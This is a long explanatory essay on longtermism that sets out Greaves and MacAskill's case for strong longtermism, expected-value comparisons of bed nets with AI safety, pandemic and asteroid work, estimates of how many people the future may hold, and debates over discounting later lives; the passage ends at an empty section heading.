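# Longtermism: The Case for Prioritising the Far Future and How to Judge It

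## What longtermism claims and how to test it

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Calls for long-term thinking about climate change or poverty usually concern decades, or at most a century, while *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes a view on which the right choice today may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. Most of the people who developed the idea are moral philosophers, many of them at Oxford, and many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Longtermism bears on that question because a donor or a government with a limited budget has to choose between helping people who are ill now and lowering risks to people who do not exist yet.

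### A weak claim and a strong one

*Introduction to longtermism*, a primer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes longtermism as a family of views rather than a single worked-out doctrine. The views differ mainly in strength. The weak claim is that the far future matters a great deal and people should do much more for it than they do. Strong longtermism claims that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. William MacAskill, a philosopher who has written much of the central literature, describes longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time, and strong longtermism as the view that it is *the* key priority.

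Someone who holds only the weak claim can give $100 to a malaria charity without contradicting that claim, as long as enough other money goes towards improving the far future. A strong longtermist would agree that the gift does good, but would say that there was very likely a much better use for the money.

*Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, a post on the same forum, tentatively proposes giving the near and the far future roughly equal weight in total. The split is meant to avoid two extremes. If people discount the future at a steady rate, a candy bar today is worth more than all of human history after some distant date. If they do not discount at all, the far future outweighs every present concern. The post does not derive the even split from anything, and one reply in the discussion objected that calculation will never produce it, because anyone who counts future lives at all will find that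 they add up to far more than the present. The objection seems correct as far as it goes, so a weak longtermist needs some other reason not to let the far future dominate, such as special duties to people now alive or doubt that anyone can steer the far future.

### The strong claim in exact form

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the standard statement of the strong claim, which uses the notions of welfare and expected value. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A net that spares a child a bout of malaria raises that child's welfare, even if the child never learns of it. Expected value is the average of an option's possible values, each weighted by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value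 of £3 even though no holder ever receives £3.

Greaves and MacAskill state strong longtermism in two versions. Axiological claims concern which options are better; deontic claims concern what one ought to do. The axiological version has two clauses, both of which apply to the most important decisions that people face today:

1. Every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
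2. Every option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

If the first clause is true, a person can start looking for good options by considering only the far future. If the second is true, most of the good those options do is in the far future. Neither clause implies the other. For example, a policy might be the best available for both the near and far future but still do most of its good this century, which would satisfy only the first clause.

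Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as everything from a distant date onwards, and suggest 100 years after the decision. They judge options by the evidence available at the time of choice, so a well-founded bet that fails still counts as a good option. The "most important decisions" are how a society or an individual donor spends money that could go to any cause, and how a person chooses a career. Strong longtermism could be true of these decisions and false of nearly all others. Greaves and MacAskill think that many times more good is available in the far future than in the near future, but they do not think that the good available in the near future is small.

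Their argument for both clauses relies on a simpler condition, the benefit ratio. The condition holds if the largest expected benefit anyone can bring to the far future, without doing net harm in the near future, is many times the largest expected benefit anyone can bring to the near future.

A small example shows why this is enough for the second clause. Suppose that the most a given sum can do in the near future is save one life, and that another use of the money does ten lives' worth of expected good in the far future and no net harm before then, a ratio of ten. The best option overall must be worth at least ten lives, so any option that reaches 90% of the best is worth at least nine. At most one of those nine can come from the near future, so at least eight must come from the far future. In general, if the ratio is *n* and "close to the best" means within a fraction *ε* of it, every such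 option does at least (1 − *ε*)*n* − 1 times as much good in the far future as in the near. The argument works only if the ratio is well above one, because with a ratio of two and the same 90% standard, the formula gives only 0.8, which leaves open that an option close to the best does more good in the near future than in the far.

The first clause can fail when some options do net harm in the near term. Suppose the example also included an option that does thirty lives' worth of good in the far future but loses twenty-five lives now. Its net value is five, so the harmless option worth ten is better overall, even though that option is far from the best for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill therefore exclude every option that does net harm in the near term. With a ratio of ten, any remaining option that reaches 90% of the best overall value also reaches at least 80% of the best far-future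 value. They consider the restriction innocuous, since none of the projects they recommend involves such harm.

According to the deontic version, in the most important decisions one ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. The axiological version concerns only how good the options are, so it does not establish this duty on its own. Many people believe that they may favour their own children, or must keep a promise, even when doing otherwise would produce more good. To get from value to duty, Greaves and MacAskill add an argument based on how much is at stake.

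### The argument as premises

The case for longtermism has three premises: the welfare of future people counts as much as that of people alive now, the future may contain a vast number of people, and some things people can do today will predictably change how that future goes.

All three premises are necessary. A vast future gives people no reason to act if they can't influence it, and only a weak reason if they can but it counts for almost nothing. Thornley's *Summary* of the 2021 paper lists just two key premises, the size of the future and the ability to improve it. Equal weight for later people is easy to leave out because few moral philosophers dispute it, but Greaves and MacAskill call it close to essential and accept that even a modest discount on later welfare would defeat their argument.

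The third premise most needs an example, because the effects of most actions seem to fade or become impossible to trace. Longtermists usually point to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but one that killed half of humanity would not be if the survivors rebuilt and went on to flourish. Because extinction is permanent, making it less likely has an effect that does not fade in the usual way.

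*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) sets out how the argument usually continues. New technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI have raised the risk of existential catastrophe to a worrying level, and societies could reduce that risk by spending more. Doing so would protect the whole human future, nearly all of which lies more than a century away. The expected benefit is therefore far greater than any benefit available within the century. If some other project were better still, its benefits would also have to lie mostly in the far future.

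Even if every step of this argument is sound, Greaves and Tarsney point out that it supports only what they call minimal longtermism, the view that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to technological risks. That might mean a shift of less than 2% of world output. The argument does not show that there are many other ways to improve the far future, that the far future matters to everyday choices such as what to have for breakfast, or that it would remain a priority after spending on it had risen a great deal. Expansive longtermism is the view that all three are true, and Greaves and Tarsney find the arguments for it much more speculative. If only the minimal form is true, they add, it would be more informative to talk about technological risks than about the far future in general. This seems a fair warning about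 the label "longtermism", which suggests a whole moral outlook when the best-supported conclusion is a limited change in how some resources are used.

### Where the idea came from

The first premise is the oldest. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* that when a person lives cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. A utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, must therefore care about future people as much as about contemporaries. Sidgwick allowed one exception, because our effects on future people are more uncertain, and much of the present dispute is about how much that uncertainty matters. In a 1928 paper on how much of its income a nation should save, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments merely because they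 are later. He blamed the habit on a weak imagination, though part of the paper works out the consequences of discounting.

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Survivors of the first war could in time rebuild, and since civilisation is only a few thousand years old, nearly all of its history may still lie ahead. The second war would destroy that future along with the last 1% of people. The comparison persuades many readers, but it does not by itself show why losing that future is so bad. Someone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody will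 ask who is harmed if that future never happens.

In 2003, Nick Bostrom argued that anyone who wants the greatest total happiness should above all maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Nick Beckstead started from somewhat broader assumptions in his 2013 doctoral thesis and concluded that what matters most, in expectation, is doing what is best for the general path our descendants will follow over millions of years or more. These views had no settled name until the late 2010s.

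Two books then introduced longtermism to general readers. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risk, and its practical demands are modest. As one reply to *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* notes, Ord calls reducing this risk "a" global priority and suggests spending roughly 0.1% of GDP on it. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues for a weaker form of longtermism. In a review for philosophers, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) questioned how much the view would change in practice. Between the two books, Greaves and MacAskill published their paper, in which they tried to show that the strong claim follows from a much wider range of moral views than Bostrom or Beckstead had assumed. The paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume of about 600 pages whose contributors include both critics and supporters.

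### The test case: $100 for nets or for AI safety

A donor has $100 to give to either bed nets or AI safety research. Insecticide-treated bed nets protect children in malarial regions. AI safety research is intended to make AI systems do what people want, and so lower the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI.

For nets, Greaves and MacAskill use a cost of around $4,000 for each life saved, or 0.025 lives per $100. The figure came from GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and GiveWell's estimates have changed since. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, the nets it funded through the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024 cost an average of $5,500 per life saved, or about 0.018 lives per $100. In May 2026 GiveWell approved $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and *Against Malaria Foundation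 — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* puts the expected number of deaths averted at 67,000. Dividing the two gives about $4,100 per death averted, but that is not GiveWell's own estimate of cost per life, and it leaves out what other funders will pay to deliver the nets. Of the three figures, the older 0.025 lives per $100 is the most favourable to nets, so it is a reasonable benchmark for AI safety to beat.

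Greaves and MacAskill treat the bed-net benchmark as only a rough upper limit on what $100 can do in the near future. GiveWell estimates that vitamin A supplements save a life for $3,500, which is slightly better, and more speculative projects might do better still. An error of that size would matter only if the near-future and far-future options came out close. The benchmark also leaves out any effect nets have on the far future. A child who survives may have descendants, and a healthier country may develop differently. Greaves and MacAskill think it unlikely that the best way to help people this century is also the best way to help people in ten thousand years, but they do not rule it out.

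The evidence for the two options is very unequal. GiveWell calls the evidence for nets exceptionally strong and cites many high-quality studies. For AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide an estimate. The donor cannot look up the second number, and has to build it from a series of judgements:

1. How large might the future be, and how much can $100 change its prospects? Until the donor has some estimate, there is nothing to compare with 0.025.
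2. Do later lives count for less? A small yearly discount, compounded over thousands of years, would hand the decision to nets.
3. Is it good that more people exist? If it is not, preventing extinction still saves the people who would have died, but the unborn generations drop out of the sum.
4. Is it more important that humanity survives for longer, or that its future goes better? AI safety work might contribute to either, and the two do not have the same value on every moral view.
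5. Will the benefit last? A safer decade followed by the same old dangers is worth much less than a permanent change.
6. Can anyone foresee whether the effects will be good on balance? Research meant to make AI safer might also speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.
7. How much should a tiny probability count? The $100 will almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, whereas the benefits of nets are well established.
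8. If AI safety is the better option, does the donor have a duty to choose it?

Governments and AI companies face similar questions, with much higher stakes, when they decide how much risk from AI to accept.

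## Estimating the size of the future and the cost of changing it

Giving $100 to bed nets saves 0.025 lives. To compare this with giving $100 to AI safety, the donor needs to estimate how many people will live in the future and how much the $100 changes the chance that they do. Greaves and MacAskill multiply the two numbers. They assume that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it and that an additional happy life makes the world better, though many people reject these assumptions.

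### How long humanity might last

Humans have never gone extinct, so the rate of human extinction can't be calculated from past cases. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, instead estimated limits on the natural rate from how long humans have survived. If natural causes carry a constant yearly extinction risk *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Humans have survived at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so a risk that high is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

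At a constant extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would survive another 87,000 years on average. Greaves and MacAskill take this as a lower limit on humanity's expected future, considering only natural causes. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year.

One worry about this method is that only survivors can look back on their own record, so a long record might reflect luck rather than safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how a species becomes able to study its past. If that ability arises through a single chance step, correcting for the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few who survived long enough to do science would mostly have developed the ability early and would see only a short record. The bias becomes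 severe if the ability takes a fixed and very long time to develop, which they consider implausible.

Estimates based on other species are longer. Mammal species last between half a million and six million years on average, and hominins (humans and their close extinct relatives) about one million, which suggests at least a million years for humanity. But unlike typical mammals, humans live almost everywhere and can prepare for some threats. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly all of them across very different environments. Greaves and MacAskill therefore also consider the interval between mass extinctions, 30 to 100 million years, and how long Earth will stay habitable for humans, around a billion years.

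These benchmarks leave out the dangers that people create. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons or engineered viruses is no evidence that it can survive these threats. A continuing risk from technology would lower all of these estimates.

### From years to lives

The next input is population. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2019 United Nations projection that world population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100, and note that most estimates of what Earth can sustain exceed 5 billion. If population resumed its historical growth, it might eventually reach about a trillion. It might also shrink for a very long time, since richer societies tend to have fewer children. Assuming a middling ten billion lives per century for a million years gives 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) lives. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far, according to Newberry's *How many lives does the future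 hold?* (2021), so even this future would contain a thousand times as many people as the past.

Space settlement is the first of two further possibilities that make the numbers much larger. The Sun will shine much as it does now for another five billion years, and a civilisation spread through the Solar System could have access to more than two billion times as much sunlight as people have today. The Milky Way has well over 250 million rocky planets at a suitable distance from their stars, and ordinary stars will continue to form for trillions of years. Greaves and MacAskill know of no scientific obstacle to settling other planets.

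The second is digital minds, meaning computer systems that have experiences. They would need no air or farmland, would survive long journeys more easily than people, and might support more conscious life with the same energy. Greaves and MacAskill count them among future "people" if their moral status is at least comparable to that of humans. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 67 people with relevant expertise, the median estimate was 90% that such minds are possible in principle, and respondents put the chance that someone will eventually create one at 73%. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. However, Shiller counts AI systems with observable traits such as agency and personality, which a system could have without having any experiences. Neither source supports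 a particular number for the far future, but together they make it hard to treat the digital scenarios as nearly impossible.

Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from Newberry, each combining a best guess at how long civilisation lasts with a conservative estimate of how many lives it can support.

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
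| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

### Why the largest scenario dominates

The expected number of future lives can be far larger than the most likely number. Suppose a donor starts with the first row's estimate of 10¹⁴ lives. A 50% chance of no future at all would only halve the expected number, but a 1% chance of 10¹⁸ lives (a trillion per century for 100 million years) would multiply it by about 100.

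The estimates in the table differ so much that a large one dominates the average at almost any probability. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the average, so it hardly matters whether the other 99.99% goes to a short or a long future on Earth.

So pessimism about the likely course of events does little to lower the average, but the average then depends mostly on the scenarios people know least about. Shiller had the same difficulty with a span of only decades, because unlikely scenarios with very many minds of certain kinds would have the most influence on an expected count. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite a range of 10¹⁸ to 10⁴⁵ future lives and advise treating such numbers with heavy caution.

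Newberry's own average is about 10³⁰ lives, and still about 10²⁸ under extremely pessimistic assumptions about the larger scenarios. Even 10³⁰ is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, because anyone who gives 10⁴⁵ lives a probability above one in a million billion already has a higher average. Either Newberry was being very cautious, or the figure in the last row should not be taken at face value.

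### Three working estimates

Greaves and MacAskill argue that any reasonable average across the scenarios is at least 10²⁴, without trying to settle on a probability for each one. They use this as their main estimate, then repeat every calculation with two much smaller numbers because they don't want their case to depend entirely on tiny chances of speculative futures.

- The main estimate, 10²⁴ lives, is what a donor would get from a 0.1% chance of the biological Solar System scenario and no chance of anything larger.
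- The low estimate, 10¹⁸ lives, corresponds to a chance of one in a billion for that same scenario, with digital minds and wider settlement ruled out completely.
- The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴ lives, is the first row of the table, with no chance at all of space settlement or digital minds.

A donor who doubts that humanity will last a million years can still estimate 10¹⁴ future lives. As Thornley notes, a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years, at ten billion lives per century, gives the same average. The restricted estimate is conservative mainly because it rules out the larger scenarios altogether, and few people could justify doing that. Someone nearly certain of extinction within a few thousand years would still get a smaller number.

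### Asteroids and pandemics

The calculation for each project multiplies the number of future lives by the reduction in extinction risk that $100 buys. The evidence is firmest for asteroid detection. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which began in 1996, tracks objects near Earth to find any on a collision course. By 2012 it had cost $71 million.

The inputs come from Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021). Before the survey, the chance that an asteroid at least 10 km wide would hit Earth within a century was about 1 in 1.5 million. Newberry assumes a 1% chance that such an impact would cause human extinction, and a 5% chance that early warning would let people avert the damage. The product of these three probabilities is a reduction in extinction risk of about 1 in 3 billion. Dividing by the cost gives a reduction of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100, which is equivalent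 to 500 million expected lives on the main estimate, 500 on the low one and 0.05 on the restricted one.

The last figure is twice the benchmark for nets, but it depends on the cost being $71 million. Newberry's estimate of the total cost of detection, including more recent spending, is around $600 million. Assuming 10¹⁴ future lives, that is about $18,000 per life, or roughly 0.006 lives per $100, which is worse than nets.

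The survey has already found most large asteroids, so further detection does less good per dollar. The remaining chance of a large impact in the next century is about 1 in 150 million, and finding the rest of the large asteroids might cost another $1.2 billion. Greaves and MacAskill put the return at 300,000 lives per $100 on the main estimate, 0.3 on the low estimate and 0.00003 on the restricted one.

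Newberry estimates a far lower cost for the same work, just under $1,800 per life assuming 10¹⁴ future lives, which would make it more cost-effective than bed nets. The estimates differ because of how they use the figure of 1 in 150 million. Newberry treats it as the chance of extinction and assumes that detection could remove nearly all of it. Greaves and MacAskill treat it as the chance of an impact, then multiply it by the 1% and the 5%, which makes the benefit 2,000 times smaller. Their version seems more consistent, since Newberry applied both factors to the earlier survey.

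For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill start from a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to assess the chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next hundred years. The estimates ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill set aside the method with the highest estimate, which its authors considered flawed, and combine the other two into a risk of about 1 in 22,000. They use the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, because an ordinary average would mostly reflect the higher number.

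They then assume that $250 billion spent on health systems would cut this risk by 1% for a century. This gives 200 million lives per $100 on the main estimate, 200 on the low estimate and 0.02 on the restricted one. These assumptions are unfavourable to pandemic work, because $250 billion is at the extreme upper end of what the programme might cost and general improvements to health systems are not the most direct way to prevent extinction. A more targeted project might well do better.

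### AI safety

AI safety has no equivalent of the asteroid record, so Greaves and MacAskill supply both inputs from judgement. The surveys available to them in 2021 tended to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%. They use 0.1% over the coming century, which they regard as highly conservative. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The calculation then runs as follows:

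1. Cutting a 0.1% risk by 1% lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000.
2. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 lowers the chance by one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹².
3. Multiplying by the number of future lives gives a benefit equivalent to saving 10¹² lives on the main estimate, 10⁶ on the low estimate and 100 on the restricted estimate.

These inputs date from when the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it, so a donor today would need newer ones.

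The second step assumes that $100 does exactly one ten-millionth as much good as $1 billion. Greaves and MacAskill think this is roughly right. Organisations in the field accept small donations and would expand if they received more. If the good done per dollar does change with scale, they expect the first dollars to do more than later ones, because sensible funders pay for the best projects first. A donor might still object to acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance, but that is an objection to relying on expected value when probabilities are tiny.

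| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past asteroid survey | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety, 2021 inputs | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets, near-future lives only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Every project beats nets on the main and low estimates, although further asteroid detection does so by a factor of only 12 on the low estimate. On the restricted estimate, AI safety is the only project still open to funding that clearly beats nets, by a factor of 4,000. Pandemic preparedness falls just short of nets, but would roughly tie with them at GiveWell's more recent average cost of $5,500 per life. The past asteroid survey also beats nets, but nobody can fund it any more.

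That margin is large enough that the AI result does not depend on an astronomically large future, such as one in which humanity settles the galaxy. With the same two AI inputs, $100 for AI safety matches nets once the future contains 25 billion lives, which is two and a half centuries at ten billion lives per century. But on cautious assumptions about the size of the future, the case for longtermism depends on the AI inputs, which have the least evidence behind them of any in the table.

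### Are the inputs arbitrary?

Changing those inputs can reverse the result. Suppose the future contains 10¹⁴ lives, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion would cut that risk by 0.001% of its value. Spending that money would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion and save 10,000 lives in expectation. That is 0.001 lives per $100, and bed nets save 25 times as many for the same money.

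Greaves and MacAskill give this example themselves, in response to the objection that their inputs are arbitrary. Hardly any field evidence constrains those inputs, unlike the figure for nets. According to the objection, if rationality allows almost any number, then the argument shows only that strong longtermism follows from the probabilities Greaves and MacAskill happen to hold.

Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this, but reply that a set of beliefs can be unreasonable even if there is no conclusive argument against it. They consider the combination of numbers that favours nets unreasonable, although they accept that this is contentious and call for more research on the key quantities.

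Their reply is stronger because the example depends on a small future as well as pessimism about AI. With the same two AI inputs and the low estimate of 10¹⁸ lives, $100 for AI safety saves ten lives, 400 times as many as nets. To prefer nets on these grounds, a donor has to be almost certain that humanity will never settle space or create digital minds, and also believe that AI poses very little danger and that money can do very little to reduce it. Some people defend each of these beliefs, but it is difficult to justify holding all of them with such confidence.

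The reply is less convincing about what $1 billion can achieve. Surveys offer some guide to the risk, but the 1% cut is only Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. A donor can instead work out how small the cut would have to be to change the answer. With 10¹⁴ future lives and a 0.1% risk, nets save more lives in expectation only if $1 billion prevents fewer than one in 400,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. That leaves a lot of room for error in the estimate, but the comparison does not account for the possibility that the research makes things worse.

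Even asteroid detection, the best-documented case, has a milder form of the same problem. Astronomers can measure how often large objects hit Earth, but the 5% chance of averting the damage is an assumption. Newberry chose that figure as a placeholder because there was so little evidence about deflecting asteroids or surviving an impact.

### Paying for research or waiting

A donor who trusts none of these estimates could fund research to improve them. Greaves and MacAskill ask the reader to suppose that every direct attempt to improve the far future looks worse than buying bed nets on present evidence, but that further research would probably show at least one to be much better. Funding that research could then do more good than buying bed nets, as long as later governments or philanthropists acted on the findings.

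For instance, a $1 million study might have a 1% chance of redirecting $1 billion from nets to a project ten times as good. At $4,000 per life, nets would have saved 250,000 people with that billion, so the switch would add the equivalent of 2.25 million lives. A 1% chance of that is worth 22,500 lives, against 250 from spending the study's budget on nets. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how much the study's value depends on whether it changes anyone's spending, since it achieves nothing if it doesn't.

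The donor could also invest the money and wait. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a national longtermist fund that would pay out whenever a good enough opportunity appeared. Later managers might misuse the money, but they point out that even a 90% chance of misuse over a century amounts to a risk of only about 2% a year. Risky investments such as shares and housing returned around 7% a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015. Greaves and MacAskill expect lower returns in future, but still well above 2%.

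Greaves and MacAskill also cite some long-lived institutions. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with part of the money locked away for 200 years, and by 1990 the two funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. The Texas Permanent School Fund dates from 1854. At a 2% yearly risk of failure, it would have had about a one in thirty chance of surviving until now. These examples may over-represent success, since failed funds are easier to forget, although they know of no large number of such government funds that failed.

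These options make it harder to reject longtermism by arguing that nobody can affect the far future. A critic would have to show that nothing people can do now has much effect, and also be nearly certain that no useful option will appear later or be found through research.

A commenter on MichaelA's *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism”* (2021) objected that it may never be possible to identify a reliably good project in advance, because the feedback that would show whether it worked arrives far too late. The commenter added that knowledge or money built up for good purposes may end up with people who have bad ones. MichaelA replied that there is extremely little evidence on how well people can forecast over such long periods when they seriously try, and that money meant for near-term causes can also fall into the wrong hands. That is a reason for at least some people to work on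 the question, but it doesn't tell the donor how much $100 of such research is worth.

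## Choosing how much to discount later lives

Every estimate so far has counted a life that begins in a million years the same as one that begins today. When governments weigh the costs and benefits of a dam or a climate policy, they usually apply a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which later benefits lose weight. If the donor applied even a small rate to lives, most of the 10¹⁴ lives in the restricted estimate would count for almost nothing.

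### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually start from a formula in Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate for goods, meaning anything people consume, from food to clean air. *δ* (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later. The term *ηg* accounts for growing wealth, where *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person and *η* (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich if *η* is 1, and a quarter as much if *η* is 2.

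If consumption grows by 2% a year, people in a century will be about seven times as rich as people are now, and with *η* at 1 an extra dollar will do them about a seventh as much good. This favours spending the dollar on someone poorer today, but it doesn't imply that later lives matter less. A child's death from malaria in 2126 would be as bad as one this year, however rich the rest of the world had become. If later generations are poorer, *g* will be negative and a dollar will do more good for them than for people now.

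*ηg* counts against projects that would only make future people richer, but it has little bearing on whether to prevent their extinction. Pure time preference directly weakens the case for longtermism because it discounts later welfare itself.

The best-known dispute over these terms concerns climate change. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts the overall rate at 1.4% a year in Nicholas Stern's review for the British government and at 4.5% for the American economist William Nordhaus. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $250,000 today at Stern's rate and about $12,000 at Nordhaus's. Part of the gap comes from *δ*. Nordhaus set it at 1.5%, while Stern rejected pure time preference and used 0.1% only to allow for the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct (Mogensen, 2022, *The only ethical argument for positive δ*).

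### The test case with a positive rate

A discount rate that makes little difference over a decade has an enormous effect over the periods that interest longtermists. At 1% a year, one life now counts as much as about 145 lives in 500 years, or about 21,000 lives in 1,000 years.

If the 10¹⁴ lives in the test case's restricted estimate are spread evenly over a million years, 10⁸ new lives begin each year. The discounted total of a very long, steady stream is roughly the yearly amount divided by the discount rate. At 1% a year, that is 10¹⁰ lives, one ten-thousandth of the undiscounted total. Since $100 for AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹², its value falls from 100 lives to about 0.01. Spending $100 on nets still saves 0.025 lives, because discounting hardly affects benefits that come within a few years.

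AI safety and nets have equal value at a discount rate of about 0.4% a year. This break-even rate falls to about 0.3% if the donor counts only lives that begin after the first century, the ones that matter for strong longtermism.

On the restricted estimate, Greaves and MacAskill rightly concede that a modest discount rate would defeat their argument. On larger estimates, the result depends on how soon the large population arrives. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of settling the Solar System, with 10¹⁷ new lives a year. At a 1% discount rate, AI safety would outperform bed nets only if the settlement reached its full size within about 1,300 years. The billions of years it might last after that would add almost nothing.

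### The case for a zero rate

Stern's refusal to discount later welfare follows Sidgwick and Ramsey. Many opponents of utilitarianism share this view, although Nordhaus described it as a product of British utilitarianism. Mogensen cites John Rawls, probably the most prominent critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, and Simon Caney, who argues that living later does not make people less deserving or their needs less pressing.

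Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, asks us to suppose that the whole universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years and then carry on, without anyone noticing. If time itself reduced the value of a benefit, there would be hardly any reason to buy your partner a present for a birthday "tomorrow". At a discount rate of 1% a year, the present would have lost more than 99.99% of its value. Someone who favours discounting could reply that a frozen millennium doesn't count because nothing happens in it. But then the discount depends on the events between now and the benefit, and the defender still has to explain why those events make later welfare less important.

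Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, argued that discounting seems natural because people confuse time with things that tend to go along with it. Later benefits are often less certain, later people may be richer, and money available now can earn a return. A planner should account for each of these where it applies, but none justifies the same yearly discount on everything. If buried nuclear waste has a 10% chance of leaking in 500 years, the planner should multiply the deaths a leak would cause by 10%. If it is certain to leak, a discount rate would treat certain deaths as though they were unlikely. The point about investment also has limits, because a government can set aside a small sum now to pay for crop losses in a century but can't do the same for ruined health.

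John Broome, a philosopher and economist, objects that discounting makes planners inconsistent. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life beginning in 2126 counts as 0.37 of a life to a planner in 2026, but as a whole life to one in 2126. Broome thinks a rational policymaker should not adopt valuations that will foreseeably conflict with later ones. Mogensen replies that the planners of different centuries are different people with different loyalties, so their disagreement is no more irrational than one between two people alive today. This seems a fair answer to Broome, but it doesn't give a reason to discount.

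### Preferences and sacrifice

*Valuing the future* (2003) gives an argument from welfare economics for a positive discount rate: if people's preferences should guide policy, and people prefer benefits now to benefits later, then policy should reflect that preference.

*Against the social discount rate*, a 1992 paper by Tyler Cowen and Parfit, answers a democratic form of this argument. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, they reply that a majority vote cannot settle whether discounting is ethical, because the future generations who would lose by it have no vote. A government might still have to follow the majority, but that concerns the authority of governments, and a private donor faces no such constraint. Impatience about one's own life also differs from indifference to someone else's. A person who takes $100 today over $110 next year gives up their own money, so the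 choice is little evidence of whether they would let one stranger's child die next century to spare another child now.

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a zero rate would require too much saving. Take a simple economy in which all income comes from capital that earns a fixed return *r*. To grow at a rate *g*, it must reinvest a share *g*/*r* of its income. With *δ* at zero, the Ramsey rule becomes *r* = *ηg*, so the best share to save is 1/*η*. If *η* is 1.5, each generation should save two-thirds of its income, a figure Arrow called "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

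Few people would accept that result, but pure time preference is a poor way to avoid it. In the same economy, with a return of 5%, Nordhaus's *δ* of 1.5% lowers the best saving rate only to about 47%. Doubling *η* to 3 lowers it to about 33% without discounting anyone's welfare. Mogensen notes that different assumptions about technical progress can also lower the figure. Parfit replied that if a sacrifice is too great to demand, we should limit what morality can demand of people, and need not pretend that those who would benefit matter less.

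### Infinite futures

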